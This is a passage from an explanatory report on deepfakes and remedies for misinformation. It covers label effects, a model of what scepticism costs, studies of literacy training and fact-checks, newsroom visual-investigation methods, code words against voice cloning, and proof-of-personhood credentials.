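The banner's result doesn't fit the trap, because accurate summaries scored higher with the banner than without it. The choice of topics may explain this. Every accurate summary without a signal and every fabricated summary with the banner was about quantum computing. If participants found the quantum texts less believable, both sets of summaries would score lower, and participants' failure to tell accurate summaries from fabricated ones without a signal would be partly due to the design.

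The working system computes its score by a formula. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and calculates

score = (1 − P) × tanh[(sum over claims of S^1.2) / 5].

S measures the support for a claim. For each source found, the system multiplies the source's reputation (from 0.1 to 1) by the cube of the share of key terms that match, and S is the sum of these products. A reputable page that matches half the terms therefore adds only 0.125. To measure inconsistency, the system has a model answer the same question five times, and P is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. The function tanh keeps the score below 1. For example, a text with five claims, each backed by two fully matching reputable sources, scores 0.98 if no answers contradict each other and 0.59 if four of the ten pairs do.

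Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 200 AI answers, 41 of them false. A randomly chosen false answer scored worse than a randomly chosen true one 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Web support alone did slightly worse than guessing, because many web pages repeat popular misconceptions. The consistency check alone reached 60 per cent, but it can't catch mistakes the model makes every time. Until the score improves, a panel based on it would show readers confident-looking support for many false answers.

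### Whether labels on some items vouch for the rest

People who are used to seeing labels on fakes might assume that unlabelled items are genuine. Spearing and colleagues describe research on this "implied truth effect", in which labelling some misleading items led people to believe that the unlabelled ones were accurate. They contrast it with the general distrust that warnings can cause, as in the experiments described earlier. Their own participants saw only one video, so the experiments can't show which reaction is more common.

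The effect of a label may depend on its wording. When some items are labeled false, people may assume that the others were checked and passed. An "AI-generated" label may mainly remind people that fakes exist.

Some extra confidence in unlabelled items is reasonable. If 10 clips in every 100 are synthetic and a platform labels half of those, 5 of the remaining 95 are synthetic, so the chance that an unlabelled clip is synthetic falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. At Instagram's labelling rate in March 2026, it falls only to about 9 per cent. It is a mistake to assume that someone has judged an unlabelled clip to be genuine, particularly since the clips most likely to escape labelling include those made to deceive.

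A platform could avoid the misunderstanding by also marking items whose genuine origin it has confirmed, which leaves a third group that nobody has checked. But as the bribery example shows, people would then doubt honest people whose recordings carry no signature. Some of them will own old phones, and others, such as people who film police or soldiers, may have good reason not to attach a record to their footage. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected to a draft of the European code on these grounds, arguing that existing data protection law wasn't enough because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed records. The final code discourages companies from including private details, but otherwise still relies on that law.

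## Strengthening readers and sources: training, fact-checking and verified identity

Signed records and watermarks help only with the files that carry them. Other remedies are meant to help people judge everything else, by training readers, correcting particular fakes or giving people better reason to believe reliable sources. Like warnings about deepfakes, any of these can backfire by making people doubt true content as well as false.

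### What doubt costs when most news is true

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, use a simple model to compare remedies. They score a population by the share of news that is true and accepted, minus the share that is false and accepted. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that people accept 60 per cent of true news and 30 per cent of false news.

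Suppose a person sees 95 true news items and 5 false ones, and accepts 57 of the true items and on average 1.5 of the false ones. Subtracting the false items accepted from the true ones gives a score of 55.5. The score would rise to 57 if the person rejected every false item, or if they still accepted 1.5 false items but accepted 61.6 rather than 60 per cent of the true ones. Acerbi and colleagues estimate the necessary rise in acceptance of true news at about one percentage point, rather than the 1.6 calculated here, using simulations that include random variation.

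| False items in every 100 | Rise in acceptance of true news that does as much good as ending all belief in false news | Points of belief in false news a remedy must remove for each point of belief in true news it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 99 |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 19 |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 9 |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 4 |
| 50 | 30 points | 1 |

The last column gives a test for any remedy that makes people more sceptical. If 5 per cent of news is false, a remedy that lowers belief in true news by one point must lower belief in false news by 19 points to keep people's beliefs as accurate overall. Such a remedy can therefore improve discernment and still leave people worse informed.

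Acerbi and colleagues also tried a version in which each false item that people accept makes them less willing to accept true ones. In the most extreme case, the score fell by about 20 points, mostly because people rejected true news. If fakes do spread doubt, that doubt could do more harm than the deception.

The model has limits. The 5 per cent figure, like the estimates that Dobber and colleagues cite, predates today's generators. It also covers only news outlets, leaving out the personal posts, group chats and memes where much synthetic media circulates. The score counts every item equally and favours people who believe too readily. Someone who believed all 100 items would score 90, far above the person in the example, although that advantage would last only until forgers noticed and made more fakes.

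### Advice about misinformation

In autumn 2022, researchers tested common remedies for misinformation on 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong. Participants in six groups each saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts were fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, in either a standard version or one the researchers had redesigned to cause less doubt. A seventh group served as a control. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

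In the United States, five of the six remedies lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13. In Poland, four remedies also lowered belief in the true statements. The redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones, and none of the remedies had a clear effect in Hong Kong. The drop in belief in both true and false statements resembles the result of the Canadian experiment, in which a video about AI fakes made people call more news false, whether or not it was.

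Only the fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the United States. The standard fact-check, which named the politician or outlet behind a false claim, lowered Americans' belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. By the table's reasoning, that is a net benefit only if more than a fifth of what people see is false. Ordinary tips on spotting false news did the least harm, with no clear effect on belief in true statements in either country. The redesigned tips, on spotting partisan bias, lowered belief in true statements in both countries without clearly lowering belief in false ones.

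When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, both harmful and beneficial, had disappeared.

### Training people to spot visual flaws

Lessons in spotting generated images often have the same side effect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes training that made people nearly 20 percentage points better at recognising AI-generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising genuine ones. If people applied the lesson to every face they saw, they would judge more faces correctly overall only if more than a fifth were fake.

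Better lessons may help people spot generated images without making them distrust genuine ones. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) divided 1,200 Americans into six groups. One group had no lesson, and the others got written hints about common flaws, the same hints with pictures, a game of finding the flaws, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how generators work. Everyone then judged ten generated images and five genuine ones. The lessons made people up to 13 percentage points better at recognising the generated images, without reducing their trust in the genuine ones.

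The researchers calculated, though, that the experiment could reliably detect only effects above 0.32 standard deviations, so it could have missed a rise in scepticism as large as the one Ternovski's warning caused with the genuine Romney clip (0.2). The hints will also become outdated. One tells people to look for extra or merged fingers, the clue that led people to reject the genuine video of Netanyahu.

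Kamali and colleagues trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk that showed 50 generated images and 7 genuine ones, and then judged 40 more. The researchers report that training raised accuracy by 9 points overall and 14 points on genuine images, which would make it unusually good at reducing false suspicion.

Those two figures show how much more one half of the analysts improved than the other half. The first half judged one set of images before the talk and a second set after it, and the other half judged the sets in the opposite order. Both halves heard the talk, so the difference in improvement mainly reflects which set was easier.

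Averaging the two halves cancels out the difference between the sets. On that basis, the share of generated images that analysts recognised rose from about 78 to 86 per cent, and the share of genuine images they called generated fell from about 36 to 33 per cent. This is consistent with the paper's own signal-detection analysis, which does average the two halves and in which d′ rose by 0.36 with no clear change in the threshold. The training therefore improved discernment without making analysts more sceptical, but the gain was smaller than reported and came mostly from catching fakes. It was also measured on images from 2024 generators, which analysts had unlimited time to study.

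### Teaching people to check sources

If trust depends on sources, lessons in checking them should work better than lessons in spotting flaws in content, and they shouldn't go out of date as generators improve. The evidence so far is mixed. Kamali and colleagues report that Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", which include advice on checking where a story comes from, improved Americans' discernment by 26.5 per cent. But the effect didn't last, and the tips didn't work at all for people who rarely used social media.

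The tips also seem to have taught people to trust well-known outlets. Acerbi and colleagues note that the tips raised acceptance of news from prominent mainstream outlets and lowered it for reliable but less well-known ones. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as happens when employers rely on reputation. Checking can also mislead people. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people who searched online to verify a false story became more likely to believe it, presumably because some of the pages they found repeated it.

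In an experiment that Acerbi and colleagues describe, however, tips on verifying information online made people more willing to accept scientific information from reliable sources they hadn't heard of. A source-checking lesson should have this effect, since the information deserved to be believed.

Readers can check news with the help of an AI model. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), one participant called a genuine story about elections in Kyrgyzstan fake, but was completely sure it was real after the model explained the country's politics and voting procedures. Such conversations reduced belief in misinformation but didn't make people better at judging news on their own. Readers still depend on the model, and their certainty is justified only if its facts are right.

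### Fact-checks of fake scandals

A fact-check deals with one item, so it needn't make people doubt anything else. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) used an experiment with 2,085 people to test how much damage fact-checks can undo. Fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal worsened people's opinion of an innocent politician and made them less willing to vote for that politician. Text-only fakes did not have these effects. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as deepfakes. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

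*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a two-country experiment with fake videos of politicians, including one that made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The damage to the politicians' reputations had mostly faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did nothing for the politicians' reputations, and media-literacy advice given beforehand had almost no effect.

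Most viewers of the second set of videos may have already doubted them because the statements were so out of character. In that case, the damage can't have depended much on viewers believing the videos, and correcting their beliefs could do little to reduce it. If so, fact-checks should help most against plausible fakes, which are also the hardest to check.

The reliability of a fact-check also depends on its author. In the Dutch experiment with the Timmermans video, a fabricated fact-check made genuine footage less credible. Trusting every fact-check does not help readers tell genuine content from fake if liars can publish fact-checks too.

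### Giving people reason to trust an outlet

Since small gains in belief in true news matter so much, outlets might do more good by earning trust than by attacking falsehoods. Acerbi and colleagues list some early attempts. Boxes that explain who reported a story, and how and why, make the story and the outlet more credible to readers. In one experiment, fact-checks published alongside opinion pieces defending journalism raised trust in the media. Ratings of outlets' reliability have mostly had inconsistent effects or none, though they improved the news diets of the 10% of people with the worst diets.

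But an unreliable outlet could print the same box. Greater trust in journalism improves discernment only if reliable outlets can show readers something that unreliable ones can't easily copy, and the obvious candidate is their verification work.

Visual investigators do that work, establishing facts from photographs, videos and satellite images. Malachy Browne, who helped found the New York Times team, describes the process roughly as follows in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*.

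1. Collect every video, photograph and post about the event, and save originals at once, before anyone deletes them.
2. Work out where each clip was filmed by matching it to maps and satellite images.
3. Put the clips in order of time and look for gaps and contradictions.
4. Compare satellite images from before and after.
5. Put the findings to the people who seem responsible, and have experienced colleagues check the reasoning.

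Browne's team used this method on videos of a strike in Iran. The reporters located the clips and so established that the first wave of attacks had hit both a school and the military site beside it. Satellite images then showed that the strikes were highly precise, which narrowed down who could have carried them out. Better generators don't directly defeat these steps, because none of them depends on whether a clip looks real. A forger would have to fake several consistent clips as well as the satellite record.

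Good investigators also avoid conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes reporters who could follow a man across several videos by his haircut. They lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they did not draw a firm conclusion.

Visual investigation has become harder and more expensive. In *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, a set of interviews by CJR, Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian says she started with a laptop and a phone, but investigators now need very expensive software. Alison Killing of the Financial Times says far less footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine, which leaves less to cross-check. In April, Planet Labs stopped releasing daily satellite images of the Middle East. Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools, says the hardest fakes to spot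 are photographs that are 99 per cent real, such as a genuine picture of a soldier with one altered badge.

Software can speed up the search, but people still have to check its results. An AI model helped the New York Times find more than 500 craters that matched 2,000-pound bombs in parts of Gaza that Israel had declared safe, and a reporter then verified every one. Browne mentions the psychological toll of watching graphic footage and expects that smaller newsrooms will be unable to do such work as budgets shrink. GIJN is more hopeful and says an outlet can start without a six-figure budget.

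Fact-checkers also need to work quickly. Poynter (2026) reports that one journalist needed only a few minutes to make a realistic fake doorbell video with Sora. After the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, the investigative group Bellingcat published each finding as soon as it had verified it, because it expected false official accounts. Waiting a day for a complete article would have let those accounts spread first.

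Showing the evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. CJR reports that after an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, respected teams analysed the same videos and contradicted one another, and several had to correct their work. Imogen Piper of the Washington Post worries more about proving that genuine footage is real than about proving that fakes are fake. No experiment described here has tested whether showing readers these methods helps them tell sound investigations from unsound ones.

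### Code words and proof of personhood

Relatives or colleagues can guard against cloned voices on the phone by agreeing on a code word in person and asking for it whenever a call involves money or an emergency. A scammer with a cloned voice would still need to know the word. The employee in Hong Kong could have stopped the video-call fraud this way.

The person who receives the call has to ask for the code word and must never say it first, or a fraudster can learn it. People forget code words, especially in a panic, so a wrong answer should lead to a call back on a known number, not a refusal. Code words improve discernment because they test the particular caller without requiring people to be warier of calls in general. But they work only between people who already know each other.

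Proof of personhood lets strangers show a website that they are real, individual people without saying who they are. Designs differ, but a typical one has four steps.

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that he or she is a real individual without a credential. The issuer might check a passport or scan an iris.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
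3. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a code. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that an issuer signed the secret, which reveals neither the secret nor the person's name.
4. The same person always produces the same code at the same site, so the site can refuse a second account. Other sites receive different codes and can't match them up.

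These credentials make it expensive to imitate a crowd. One operator could have run all of the hundreds of X accounts that shared the fake war clip. With credentials, an operator who wanted 500 accounts would need 500 people to lend theirs. If each person charged $10, a made-up price, the total would be $5,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government.

A credential shows that a person holds an account, but not that the person wrote its posts or that the posts are true. A person can pass the check and then post generated text. The credential therefore helps readers judge how many people hold an opinion, but does little to help them judge whether a video is genuine.

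One objection to verified identity is the risk to privacy. Cryptography can hide a person's name from websites, but the credential's issuer still knows who applied, and an issuer that scans irises may hold data that people can't change if it leaks. A government could also require a weaker design that lets it trace accounts, which would deter the people who most need anonymity, such as those who film soldiers or police.

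The other is exclusion. Refugees may have no passport, some people have no smartphone, and scanners can't read everyone's eyes. If most people had credentials, readers and websites would treat an account without one as a probable bot, just as widespread camera signatures would cast doubt on an honest person's unsigned video. Several issuers accepting different kinds of evidence would let more people get credentials, but would also make it easier for one person to get two.
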